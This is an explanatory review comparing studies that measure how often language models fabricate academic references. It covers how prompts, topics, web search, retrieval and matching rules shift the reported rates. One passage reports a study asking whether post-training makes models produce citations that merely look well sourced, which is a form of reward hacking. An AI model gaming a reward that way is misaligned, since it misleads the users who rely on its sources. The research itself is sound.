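Model size predicts fabrication much less well across families than within them. Qwen3-235B, a 235-billion-parameter model released in July 2025, had a fabrication rate of 76.1%, compared with 61.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023. Whether a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameter values that let anyone run it, also seems to matter little. The five open models Naser tested averaged 41.3% and the five closed ones 42.3%. In the biomedical test, the open model DeepSeek-R1 fabricated less often than 10 of the 15 closed models.

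Newer versions of a model do not always fabricate fewer citations. In Naser's test, the fabrication rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but it rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Under a looser matching rule, the changes were smaller but in the same directions, with the GPT rate falling from 16.7% to 9.3% and the Claude rate rising from 19.2% to 22.8%. To explain the rise, Naser suggests that Anthropic may have changed the training data, tuned the model in a way that affected citations, or not tested citation accuracy, but the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

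OpenAI's larger models also improved unevenly. Topaz and colleagues measured fabrication rates of 35.9% for GPT-4o, from May 2024, and 36.4% for GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The rate for GPT-5.5, released four months later, was 14.5%. Topaz and colleagues caution that newer models may do better partly because their training data is more recent.

The training that turns a model into an assistant, after it has learned to predict text, may also affect the fabrication rate. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models at successive stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models, which have not had this later training, to 56.7% in models that have. This could mean that the later training rewards answers that merely look well sourced. Naboulsi notes that the models may simply have become better at following instructions, including requests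 for citations.

### DeepSeek-V3.1 in three tests

Six models appear in at least two of the three tests. The table gives the share of references that each team counted as fabricated, except that the figures for Topaz and colleagues are shares of responses.

| Model | Xu and colleagues | Naser | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.2% | 28.9% | 43.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 33.5% | 48.1% |
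| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% | not tested | 50.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | not tested | 49.4% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 45.3% | 83.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not tested | 56.8% | 32.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has three very different rates. Its result in the biomedical test can look even worse, because only 45.4% of its responses gave a real paper with a working identifier. But another 10.7% named a real paper without one, and Xu and colleagues would have counted those as real. The fair comparison is therefore between 14.2% and 43.9%. The tests differed in several ways that could produce such a gap:

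- Xu and colleagues let the model choose any papers related to an example, and Naser let it choose any on a broad topic. Topaz and colleagues wanted a reference for one particular passage, so a model could not fall back on the best-known papers so easily.
- Naser's matching rule took authors and year into account, while the other two teams decided whether a paper existed by its title. With Naser's looser threshold, DeepSeek's rate falls from 28.9% to 14.0%.
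- The subjects were different. Biomedicine alone probably doesn't explain the high rate in the third test, because in Naser's test the biomedical rate was slightly below the overall average.
- Most of the biomedical passages had already carried a fabricated reference.
- Xu and colleagues ran each request between 4 and 12 times, and Naser ran each prompt three times. Models repeat real references more often than fabricated ones, so famous papers count many times over.
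- Half of Xu and colleagues' runs had search turned on, but this barely affected DeepSeek, which fabricated 14.7% without it and 13.8% with it.

Repetition has a fairly large effect on the measured rate. When Xu and colleagues repeated a request to DeepSeek, an average of 58% of its real references were repeats of titles it had already given, compared with 23% of its fabricated ones. If they had counted each title once per request, DeepSeek's fabrication rate would have been roughly 23% instead of 14%. Naser's data show the same pattern. References that a model gave in at least two of three runs were real 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those it gave in only one.

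For DeepSeek, the matching rule could account for the whole difference between the first two tests, since the looser threshold lowers the rate in Naser's test to 14.0%, almost exactly what Xu and colleagues found. But for Llama 4 Maverick, Naser's rate was already lower than Xu and colleagues' rate, and the looser threshold widens the gap by lowering it to 11.8%. So the close agreement for DeepSeek is probably partly luck.

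From the computer science test to the biomedical one, DeepSeek's fabrication rate tripled, Maverick's hardly changed and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell. If one test were simply harder, every model's rate would have moved in the same direction. No single correction factor can therefore convert the results of one test into those of another.

Model rankings can also differ between studies. Of the five models tested by both Naser and Topaz et al., Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest fabrication rate in Naser's test and the lowest in the biomedical test. It declined 14.9% of the biomedical requests, but refusals alone don't account for its low rate, because it also fabricated the least among the requests it answered, at about 38%. Under Naser's looser threshold, it is still the worst of the five, at 22.8%. Neither study explains the reversal.

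### GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini

GPT-5 fabricated 50.9% of its references in the test by Xu and colleagues, while the smaller GPT-5-mini fabricated 11.4% in Naser's test. Larger models did better within every family above, so one would expect GPT-5 to have the lower rate.

Part of the gap comes from combining runs with and without search. GPT-5 fabricated 42.5% of its citations without search and 59.0% with search and step-by-step reasoning turned on. Naser didn't use search, so 42.5% is the better figure to compare with Naser's 11.4%.

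The instructions probably matter more. Xu and colleagues required an exact number of references, and GPT-5 supplied nearly all of them. Naser told models to cite only papers they were confident existed. GPT-5-mini returned about three references per request, although the prompts asked for either five or at least eight, while Llama 4 Scout returned more than seven. GPT-5-mini may have left out the references it was least confident about, but GPT-5 could not do so and still supply the required number.

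The candidate lists could also make GPT-5-mini look better than it is. If a model recalls few papers but still picks five from each list, the picks make up much of its total. Suppose 2,500 of GPT-5-mini's 3,555 references came from the lists and were all real. Its 406 fabricated references would then be 38% of the remaining 1,055, not far from GPT-5's 42.5%. The 2,500 is hypothetical because Naser's totals by model combine recalled and picked references.

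The matching rules can't explain the gap, because Naser's rule was stricter and would tend to raise GPT-5-mini's rate. The subjects may contribute, as GPT-5 was tested only on computer science and had very high fabrication rates in some areas of it, such as 93.0% in digital libraries. Someone would have to give both models the same prompts to find out which is more reliable.

### Tests of newer models

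The newest model in the three tests is Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026. As of early December 2026, no published test seems to measure how often models released since June fabricate references when asked for them.

The most informative recent study is *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026). The researchers tested GPT-5.5, which came out in April, without access to search. They gave it the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. They ran every request at two settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering.

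At low effort, software matched 78.3% of the references, found a possible match for another 9.4%, and could not trace 12.4%. At high effort, it matched 84.8% and could not trace 6.8%. Mobini and colleagues point out that failing to find a reference doesn't prove that the work doesn't exist.

These figures are lower than the 14.5% that Topaz and colleagues found for GPT-5.5, but not by much given how different the tasks were. The 1,000 papers came from leading journals and dated from 1999 to 2021, and GPT-5.5 could choose any related work. Both factors should make the task easier than filling a gap in a biomedical passage. The share of matched references at low effort still varied by field, from 53.3% to 85.6%.

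Other recent work is harder to compare. Naboulsi's study (November 2026) tested open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, well below the current frontier. A language model with web search judged the citations, and for part of the study it failed to confirm some real works, so Naboulsi treats the rates from that period as upper bounds. *HalluHard* (2026), a test based on long conversations, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and more than 30% with it. Both rates include failed references and real sources that don't support the claim.

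Developers report a new model's abilities and risks in a system card, but the hallucination results quoted from these cards tend to concern facts in general. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released in April, and describes tests of factual hallucinations and input hallucinations, neither of which is specific to references.

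*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a small pilot, used Claude Sonnet 5 to check references that the researchers supplied. The model caught all ten of the outright fabrications.

Independent testers have also measured how newer models handle facts. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, ranked first for factual recall in the AA-Omniscience test but 15th on a measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could refuse or admit ignorance. If it treats references the same way, it would know more real papers than earlier models but might still invent one when it can't recall a real one.

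## Experiments that change the prompt, the topic or access to search

Comparing two published rates rarely shows why they differ, because the studies usually differ in model, subject and request all at once. An experiment that keeps the model the same and changes one other thing can show more. A few teams have run experiments like this, or close to it, changing the topic, the wording of the request, or whether the model could look papers up.

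### Familiar and unfamiliar disorders

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o fabricates more citations on less familiar topics within a single field. In June 2025, they asked it for six literature reviews of about 2,000 words, each with at least 20 peer-reviewed sources. The reviews covered three mental disorders. Major depression is well known and heavily researched, binge eating disorder less so, and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance that others barely notice) least of all. For each disorder, one prompt asked for a general overview and another for a review of digital treatments.

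| Disorder | Fabricated, general overview | Fabricated, digital treatments | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 29% |
| All three | 17 of 102 (17%) | 18 of 74 (24%) | 20% |

GPT-4o fabricated citations far less often on depression than on the other two disorders. The difference was statistically significant, although each cell in the table comes from a single response. The narrower prompt had a less clear effect. It nearly tripled the fabrication rate for binge eating disorder but lowered it for body dysmorphic disorder, and the overall difference between 17% and 24% was not significant.

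A shortage of literature cannot fully explain this pattern. Linardon and colleagues note that researchers have run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. If fabrication depended only on how much there was to cite, body dysmorphic disorder would have had the highest rate. But GPT-4o gave only 17 references in its review of that disorder, the only time it gave fewer than the 20 requested, and it may have left out some that it would otherwise have invented.

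The narrower prompt also had mixed effects on the accuracy of the real references. For depression, the share with every detail right fell from 76% to 50%, but for body dysmorphic disorder it rose from 14% to 54%. Linardon and colleagues also describe an earlier test of Google's Bard by McGowan and colleagues, in which a narrow question produced better references than a broad one. None of Bard's ten references on hallucinations in schizophrenia was accurate. All five of its references on using language processing to assess suicidal behavior had the titles of real papers but the wrong authors.

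### Narrower questions in economics

Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, tested narrow questions on many more topics. They wrote prompts for every topic in the *Journal of Economic Literature*'s subject classification, at several levels of detail, and gave them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. More than 30% of GPT-3.5's references and more than 20% of GPT-4's did not exist.

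Both models fabricated more references as the prompts became more specific. *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations* reports that 57% of GPT-4's references were real at the narrowest level, so about 43% were fabricated, roughly twice the model's overall rate. Even at the broadest level, fewer than 90% of the references were real. A team that asked only narrow questions would therefore have published a much higher rate for the same model and subject, using the same method to judge the references.

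This is better evidence than the binge eating result because it covers a whole discipline and two models. But narrow questions differ from broad ones in at least two ways: fewer papers would answer them, and those papers are usually less famous, so a model has probably seen them less often in training. Comparing narrow topics that have a few very famous papers with narrow topics that have many obscure ones could separate the two effects.

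### Recent papers

Naser varied the period the papers should come from. In one prompt, Naser asked ten models for the "most important and influential papers" on a topic, and in the other, asked the same models for the "most significant recent advances (2020–2025)". The instructions were otherwise nearly identical. Naser calls the first wording "seminal", although that word isn't in the prompt.

Asking for recent work raised the fabrication rate from 55.0% to 74.1%. The rate rose for all ten models, by between 12 percentage points (GPT-5-mini) and 24 (Llama 4 Scout). This consistency is some of the best evidence that a small change in a prompt can change the rate. Recent papers have had less time to be cited, and some came out after the models' training data ended. Without the request for recent work, the models could also choose papers from any year, which is easier in itself.

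In some of Naser's prompts, the models picked papers from candidate lists, which would explain why the overall rate of 41.7% is lower than both. Naser does not say how many references came from the lists, but the number of responses allows an estimate. Each model gave 1,515 responses. The control prompts account for 303, and requests for papers from memory should account for 606 (101 topics, two wordings and three repeats). The remaining 606 presumably came from the prompts with lists.

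If each model had named eight papers per request from memory and picked five from each list, it would have given 7,878 references, 62% of them from memory. Several models' totals are close to this. If the models fabricated about 65% of the references they recalled, and 5% of the ones they picked from lists failed to match a database record, the overall rate would be about 42%.

The lists may not be the whole explanation. A 19-point gap across about 43,000 recalled references should give a chi-squared statistic (a test value that grows with the sample) of around 1,700. Naser reports 917.6, which would fit a comparison of about 23,000 references. Naser may have removed repeated references before comparing the wordings. That would have raised both fabrication rates, because models repeat real references more often than fabricated ones. The dataset is public, so readers could check this.

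Xu and colleagues also found far more fabrication among references dated 2025 than among those dated 2000, but they sorted the references by the year the model wrote and did not vary the year in their prompts. If a model tends to give invented papers recent dates, fabrication rates will be higher for recent years even if the model recalls new papers just as well as old ones.

The dates of real and fabricated references differ much less in Naser's data, where the real ones were 11.7 years old on average and the fabricated ones 10.5. The wording test is therefore better evidence than the rates by year that recency has an effect.

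### Quotas and stricter instructions

A model that can accurately cite only five relevant papers can meet a request for five. If the user insists on 20, it has to list fewer, repeat some or make up the rest. Longer lists are therefore likely to contain more fabrications.

Xu and colleagues asked for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time, and collected 120 references at each size for every combination of model, area and search setting. They found no consistent relationship between the size of the request and the fabrication rate. The models may have run short of suitable papers well before the tenth reference, since they fabricated about half of the references overall.

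Chen and colleagues, who also tested computer science, did find that accuracy fell as they asked for more references. But they checked every field of each reference, while Xu and colleagues compared only titles. Longer lists could contain more errors in author names and DOIs without more invented papers.

A cardiology study suggests that ChatGPT-5 with web search available may fabricate more references when asked for longer lists. Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, asked it about four topics in cardiac resynchronization therapy, which uses a pacemaker to coordinate the heart's contractions. When they asked for ten references at a time, it fabricated none. When they then asked for lists as long as those in published systematic reviews, between 11 and 22 references, it fabricated ten references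 (17%). Nine of those ten were on an emerging topic.

The longer requests were also limited to clinical trials and cohort studies published before a certain date. These limits could have caused some of the fabrications, because they reduce the number of papers that qualify. Di Febo and colleagues also submitted each prompt only once.

Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, varied how strictly their prompts required citations. They generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot and checked the references against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. The rate of "invalid or inconsistent" references was higher when the requirements were stricter. Prompts without such requirements more often led to unsupported claims in the text.

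This result fits the idea that models invent references to satisfy an instruction. However, the category "invalid or inconsistent" covers wrong details as well as fabricated works, so the result doesn't show how much fabrication increased. The sample was also small, with 36 documents across four systems, or nine each.

At the other extreme, Naser's control prompts banned citations. The lack of references in the replies mostly shows that the models followed this instruction, though Naser concludes from it that fabrication is "induced, not intrinsic". Naser's software also detected a reference only if it found at least two signs of a formal one, such as an author and year together with a journal name, so it could have missed a passing mention of an invented study.

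The rest of the wording may matter too, but researchers have rarely tested it separately. Xu and colleagues' prompt asked for "realistic and credible references", which could lead a model to produce references that merely look real. It also banned apologies and any text outside the list, so a model following these instructions could not express uncertainty.

Every prompt also included an example paper. Xu and colleagues attribute Grok 4 Fast's 100% rate in artificial intelligence to overfitting to these examples, but they did not run the same requests without them, so it is unclear how far the rate would have fallen.

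### Turning on search

When Xu and colleagues turned on online search and step-by-step reasoning together, the average fabrication rate rose slightly, from 52.7% to 54.8%. For nine of the 13 models, the rate changed by less than one percentage point. This is surprising because search should have a much larger effect than wording, since a model that can look up a paper doesn't need to reconstruct it from memory.

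Many of the models probably did not search, or did not use the results, so this probably doesn't mean that search is useless. Xu and colleagues used a third-party service to reach the models, and they warn that its settings may not have activated each company's full search tools. If nine models had begun looking up papers, their rates would probably have moved by more than a point in one direction or the other.

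The larger changes are hard to interpret because search and reasoning changed together, and either could be responsible. The rate for Baidu's ERNIE fell by 7.7 points, and the rate for GPT-5 rose by 16.4. More reasoning does not always hurt, since it made GPT-5.5's references easier to trace in the test by Mobini and colleagues. The largest increase, 18.7 points, was for the small ByteDance model that often broke the required format. Its published rates imply that only about 15% of its usable references came from runs with search and reasoning on.

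In the cardiology study, Di Febo and colleagues used ChatGPT-5 through the ordinary website with web search available, and it fabricated no references in its lists of up to ten. GPT-5 fabricated 59.0% of its references in the computer science test with the search setting on. The subjects and prompts differed, but a gap this large suggests that the website's search worked and the search setting in the computer science test did not. Di Febo and colleagues did not repeat their prompts with search turned off, so they could not measure its effect directly.

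Web search doesn't guarantee real references. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) repeated the same researchers' earlier economics study in April 2025, giving the same prompts to a version of GPT-4o with web search. At least a third of the model's references were not real, and it cited sources such as the website Investopedia although the prompt asked for published papers. In the earlier study, GPT-4 without search had fabricated just over 20% of its references. The model had changed as well, so the comparison doesn't show that search made the results worse.

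A system can prevent fabrication more reliably if it lets the model cite only passages the system has retrieved. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built around a database of 45 million open-access papers. For each question, software finds relevant passages, ranks them and gives the best ones to the model. The model writes an answer with numbered citations that each point to one of those passages. It then critiques its draft, searches again if something is missing, and checks that statements have citations. Ai2's *Now in Nature* announced in February 2026 that *Nature* had accepted the work, but the figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

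| System | Fabricated, computer science | Fabricated, biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar, 8-billion-parameter model | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieval | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no retrieval | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 78.7% | 94.8% |

The zeros follow mostly from the design, because a citation that points to a passage in the database cannot refer to a paper that doesn't exist, however unreliable the model's memory is. The OpenScholar model is Llama 3.1 8B with further training, so the two differ in training as well as retrieval. But the further training can hardly explain a fall from over 90% to zero.

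The high rates without retrieval also depend on the questions. GPT-4o fabricated 20% of its references in the mental health reviews and 36% in the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, but 94.8% here. Specialists chose papers in their own areas and then wrote the biomedical questions, aiming for complex ones. If narrow questions produce more fabrication, as they did in economics, this test would be very hard. The versions of GPT-4o may also have differed.

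Retrieval reduced the problem of unsupported citations but did not solve it. Asai and colleagues scored each system from 0 to 100 on whether citations supported its statements. On the computer science questions, GPT-4o scored 0.1 when it had to supply papers from memory and 31.1 when it received passages from the database. The full OpenScholar process raised this to 39.5, and the smaller model scored 47.9.

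### Dead links and invented titles

Systems with web search often cite web addresses instead of full references, and researchers have measured how many of those addresses work. The results can look like fabrication rates, but a link can work or fail whether or not the cited paper exists. In the earlier example of the imaginary seagrass paper by Lindqvist and Hale, a model could describe the paper perfectly but give a dead link, and a link check would count that real reference as a failure. The model could also invent a different paper and attach a link that opens a real one, which the check would pass.

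In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten commercial systems. They counted a dead link as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page, and as stale if it did. A dead link to a real page that was never archived would therefore wrongly count as hallucinated. They did not count invented bibliographic entries.

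This rule classed 3.0% to 13.3% of links as hallucinated, depending on the system, and 5.4% to 18.5% did not work for one reason or the other. These figures are a poor measure of how many of the cited papers exist, partly because many links lead to ordinary web pages. In a second set of questions, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit.

Rao and colleagues also compared ordinary search with deep research agents, which carry out many searches and write a long report. The two agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight systems with ordinary search. But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight ordinary systems, so agents in general may be no worse than ordinary search.

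The comparison between Google's two products is more informative because both used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model hallucinated 4.8% of its links with ordinary search and 13.3% as a deep research agent. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may combine the URLs of pages it has retrieved into new URLs, though they could not inspect how the agent works.

Their last experiment gave three models a tool for checking their own links while they answered questions. On the same questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify between 10% and 20% of the final links, often because a website blocked automated visits. In an earlier trial, the much smaller GPT-5-nano still had 7.5% dead links because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

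A tool like this would miss many fabricated references. In the mental health reviews, 33 fabricated references came with a DOI, and 21 of those DOIs opened an unrelated article.

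## How rules for partial errors change the rate

The coding rule for references that are only partly wrong can change the fabrication rate more than the prompt does. When Naser asked for recent papers instead of influential ones, the rate rose by 19 percentage points. Loosening the matching rule lowers the overall rate in the same test by 24 points.

### Four rates from one set of references

Naser's software scored how closely each reference matched a database record:

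*score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)*

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. If the titles share six words and contain eight distinct words in total, the similarity is 6/8, which gives 45 of the 60 points for the title.

Naser sorted the 29,028 references that scored below the 80-point threshold into four groups: "probable real" (65–79 points, 58.3% of these references), "near miss" (50–64, 31%), "distant chimera" (30–49, 4.7%) and "fabrication" (below 30, 6.0%). The fabrication rate therefore depends on which groups a study counts as fabricated.

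| References counted as fabricated | Number | Share of all 69,557 |
|---|---|---|
| Score below 80 | 29,028 | 41.7% |
| Score below 65 | 12,089 | 17.4% |
| Score below 50 | about 3,100 | 4.5% |
| Score below 30 | about 1,740 | 2.5% |

The highest rate is almost 17 times the lowest, although the models, prompts and references are the same.

None of these lines cleanly separates real works from invented ones. Suppose a real paper has a title of 12 different words, and a model drops the subtitle and gives only the first seven. Even with the right authors and year, the reference scores 75, so it counts as hallucinated in the main results. An invented reference can score nearly as high. "Carbon storage in dredged seagrass beds", the made-up paper from the first section, would score 70 if a real paper called "Carbon storage in seagrass beds" had come out in the same year, even with no authors in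 common.

The 2.5% figure certainly underestimates how many works don't exist. A plausible invented title uses the ordinary vocabulary of its field, so it usually shares several words with some real title and scores above 30.

A small validation test suggests that a cutoff of 65 comes closest to the true rate. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from each of three score groups. It judged all 75 references scoring 80 or more to be real, along with 71 of the 75 scoring 65 to 79 and 8 of the 75 scoring lower. If these proportions hold for the whole dataset, about 17% of the references were not real, and around 60% of those Naser counted as hallucinated referred to real works. The samples are small, and the model may have accepted some near-matches, but its judgments would have to be badly wrong for the true figure to be close to 41.7%.

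The choice of threshold also changes which models look best.

| Model | Rate, below 80 | Rank | Rate, below 65 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 1 | 9.3% | 1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 2 | 17.8% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 3 | 14.0% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 4 | 11.8% | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 5 | 16.7% | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 6 | 23.8% | 10 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 7 | 18.1% | 7 |
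| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 8 | 19.2% | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 9 | 18.0% | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 10 | 22.8% | 9 |

In Naser's table, loosening the threshold moves Maverick into the top three in place of GPT-5-nano and drops Kimi K2.5 to last place, although Naser writes that the top three and bottom two models are the same at both thresholds. About 23% of Kimi's references scored between 65 and 79, compared with 30% to 34% for the four models ranked below it under the stricter threshold, so those models gained more from the looser one. Naser wrongly attributes Kimi's fall to an unusually large share of references in that range.

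The gaps between models also shrink. Maverick's rate is almost three times GPT-5-mini's at the stricter threshold, but the two are only 2.5 points apart at the looser one. Most of Maverick's failures were distorted versions of real papers. GPT-5-mini made fewer errors of this kind, and 37% of its failures were "distant chimeras", which resemble real works only loosely.

### Titles, identifiers and authors

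Topaz and colleagues judged whether a work existed by its title alone, then checked the other fields separately. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper, 12.0% gave a real title without a working identifier, and 30.9% gave a real title and an identifier that led to the paper. Models declined in the remaining 1.7%.

Of all responses, 14.9% were correct in every field. The same responses could therefore produce at least three failure rates without counting any declined response as a failure.

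| What counts as a failure | Share of all responses |
|---|---|
| No paper has the title | 55.4% |
| No paper has the title, or no identifier leads to it | 67.4% |
| Any error in the title, identifier, journal, year or authors | 83.4% |

The share of references with a working identifier depends on which identifiers the researchers accept. When Topaz and colleagues accepted only PubMed numbers and ignored DOIs, that share fell from 30.9% to 18.0%. The fabrication rate stayed at 55.4% because it depends only on titles.

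Author errors account for most of the increase from the second rate to the third. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in 51.7%. A rule that ignores authors can hide a large difference between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a real title and working identifier almost equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses. But Opus gave the correct author list in 78.7% of those responses and Sonnet in 28.7%. Opus got every field right in 54.6% of all its responses, the best result of any model, and Sonnet in 19.9%.

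Even this author rule is lenient in one way, because a model could stop at any point and write "et al." as long as the names it gave matched the start of the real author list, in order. A model that gave the first author and "et al." would pass, while one that gave the same first author and guessed the rest incorrectly would fail, even if neither could have named the coauthors.

The more fields researchers check, the fewer references count as entirely correct. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models that could search the web the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a full entry for each in BibTeX, a standard bibliography format. They checked up to nine fields per entry. The models got 83.6% of fields right but 50.9% of entries entirely right.

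Errors tended to occur together. If they had been independent, fewer than a quarter of the entries would have been entirely right. Rao and Callison-Burch found that in some entries the author, title and venue were all wrong, which suggests that the model had described a different paper. In others, only one field was wrong. A count of wrong fields can't distinguish a few badly wrong entries from many slightly wrong ones, though a reader would care about the difference.

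### Declined responses

Leaving out the 409 declined responses in the biomedical test raises the overall rate only slightly, from 55.4% to 56.3%. But it more than doubles the rate for Claude Opus 4.8, from 10.2% to 21.3%, because that model declined 52.1% of the time.

Neither figure measures how often a user gets something useful. Opus 4.8 named a real paper in 37.7% of responses, the share left after subtracting those it fabricated or declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so at least twice as often, and it fabricated less among the requests it answered. If Opus 4.8 declined mainly the hardest passages, the comparison is even less favorable to it, because the requests it answered would have been easier than average.

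However, declining may have been the best answer for passages that had no suitable source. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the papers were relevant, so their data can't show which model handled these passages better.

### Two errors out of three

*Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, Descamps and colleagues, 2024) counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. This rule falls between a title check and a full check.

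The researchers tested whether chatbots could find the studies for a systematic review, which tries to collect all the research on a question. They chose 11 reviews from 2020 of randomized trials on the rotator cuff, the muscles and tendons around the shoulder joint. In July 2023, they gave each review's criteria to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard and asked for trials that met them. They made each request with and without a minimum number of papers and kept the version that produced more references. If a larger share of references is invented in longer lists, this choice would have raised the rates.

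| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 139 | 119 | 104 |
| Hallucinated | 55 (40%) | 34 (29%) | 95 (91%) |
| Also in the original review | 13 (9%) | 16 (13%) | 0 |

The paper gives a total of 471 references, but the three models produced only 362. The other 109 appear to be the references in the original reviews. This doesn't affect the rates, which use the correct totals for each model.

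Bard often listed several versions of the same invented paper. In one list, four of five titles began with "Tranexamic acid for the prevention of bleeding in arthroscopic". The two GPT models did better but often did not follow the request. Only 39% of GPT-3.5's real references and 49% of GPT-4's were to randomized studies.

Chelli and colleagues also checked the details of the references they had not counted as hallucinations. For both GPT models, the title was right in 99% and the full author list in 87%, but the DOI was right in only 16% for GPT-3.5 and 20% for GPT-4. If they had also counted a wrong DOI as a hallucination, the rates would have been about 89% for GPT-3.5 and 85% for GPT-4, and GPT-4's advantage would have shrunk from 11 percentage points to about four.

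The two-out-of-three rule, applied literally, would let some invented papers pass. If a model makes up a title but gives a real researcher and the year of one of that person's papers, only one of the three fields is wrong. Chelli and colleagues can't have accepted many such references, though, because only one passing reference from each GPT model had a wrong title.

### One reference under every rule

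Suppose Marta Lindqvist, the imaginary ecologist from the first section, wrote "Eelgrass growth in sheltered bays" with four colleagues in 2020. A model's citation has the exact title and lists Lindqvist first, but the four coauthors are made up and the year is given as 2021.

Under Naser's formula, the title earns 60 points. One of the five listed names is right, which earns four of the 20 author points. The wrong year earns nothing, so the total is 64, just below even the looser threshold.

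Naser doesn't give the exact formulas for author overlap and year agreement, so this calculation assumes one for each. If a year off by one earned half the points, the score would be 74. If a correct first author earned all the author points, it would be 80, and the reference would pass at both thresholds. Under the original assumptions, the same reference with the right year would score 84 and count as confirmed, even with four invented coauthors. The year therefore determines whether this reference is confirmed, although inventing four people is surely the more serious error.

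*Testing Our Foundations* presents a reference from a 2025 computing education paper as an example of a hallucinated reference. Its title belongs to a real paper about programming with Microsoft's Copilot, but the year is off by one and all three authors are wrong.

| Rule | Eelgrass reference | Copilot reference |
|---|---|---|
| Title only (Xu and colleagues; Topaz and colleagues) | Real | Real |
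| Two of title, first author and year wrong (Chelli and colleagues) | Real | Hallucinated |
| Score below 65 or 80 (Naser) | Hallucinated, 64 points | Hallucinated, 60 points |
| Any wrong author | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

Walters and Wilder treated minor mistakes in a title or author list as errors in a real reference. They would classify the eelgrass paper that way only if they considered four invented coauthors a minor mistake.

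References with partial errors can make up a large share of those that researchers call fabricated. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes 100 references, all called fabricated, that the researcher Ansari had sorted by hand. Ansari classed 66 as total fabrications and 27 as real references with some details corrupted. Four of the other seven had an identifier that belonged to a different work. Someone who counted only the total fabrications would exclude 34 of the 100.

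### Errors in references written by people

The main argument for a lenient rule is that people also make mistakes in references. A study that counts every wrong detail as a fabrication would find many fabrications even in papers from the 1990s, long before chatbots.

Medical researchers have measured citation errors for decades. Cochrane's *Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals* collected 66 surveys of reference accuracy and found a median citation error rate of 38%. Its literature searches ended in 2007, so the figure may not apply to current journals, where authors often use software to import references.

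Walters and Wilder found substantive errors in 24% of GPT-4's real references, a lower rate than surveys of journals have found for human authors. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was more careful, because some of those surveys also count small slips, such as a wrong journal abbreviation, that Walters and Wilder might have treated as formatting errors. The comparison also leaves out the references that GPT-4 invented.

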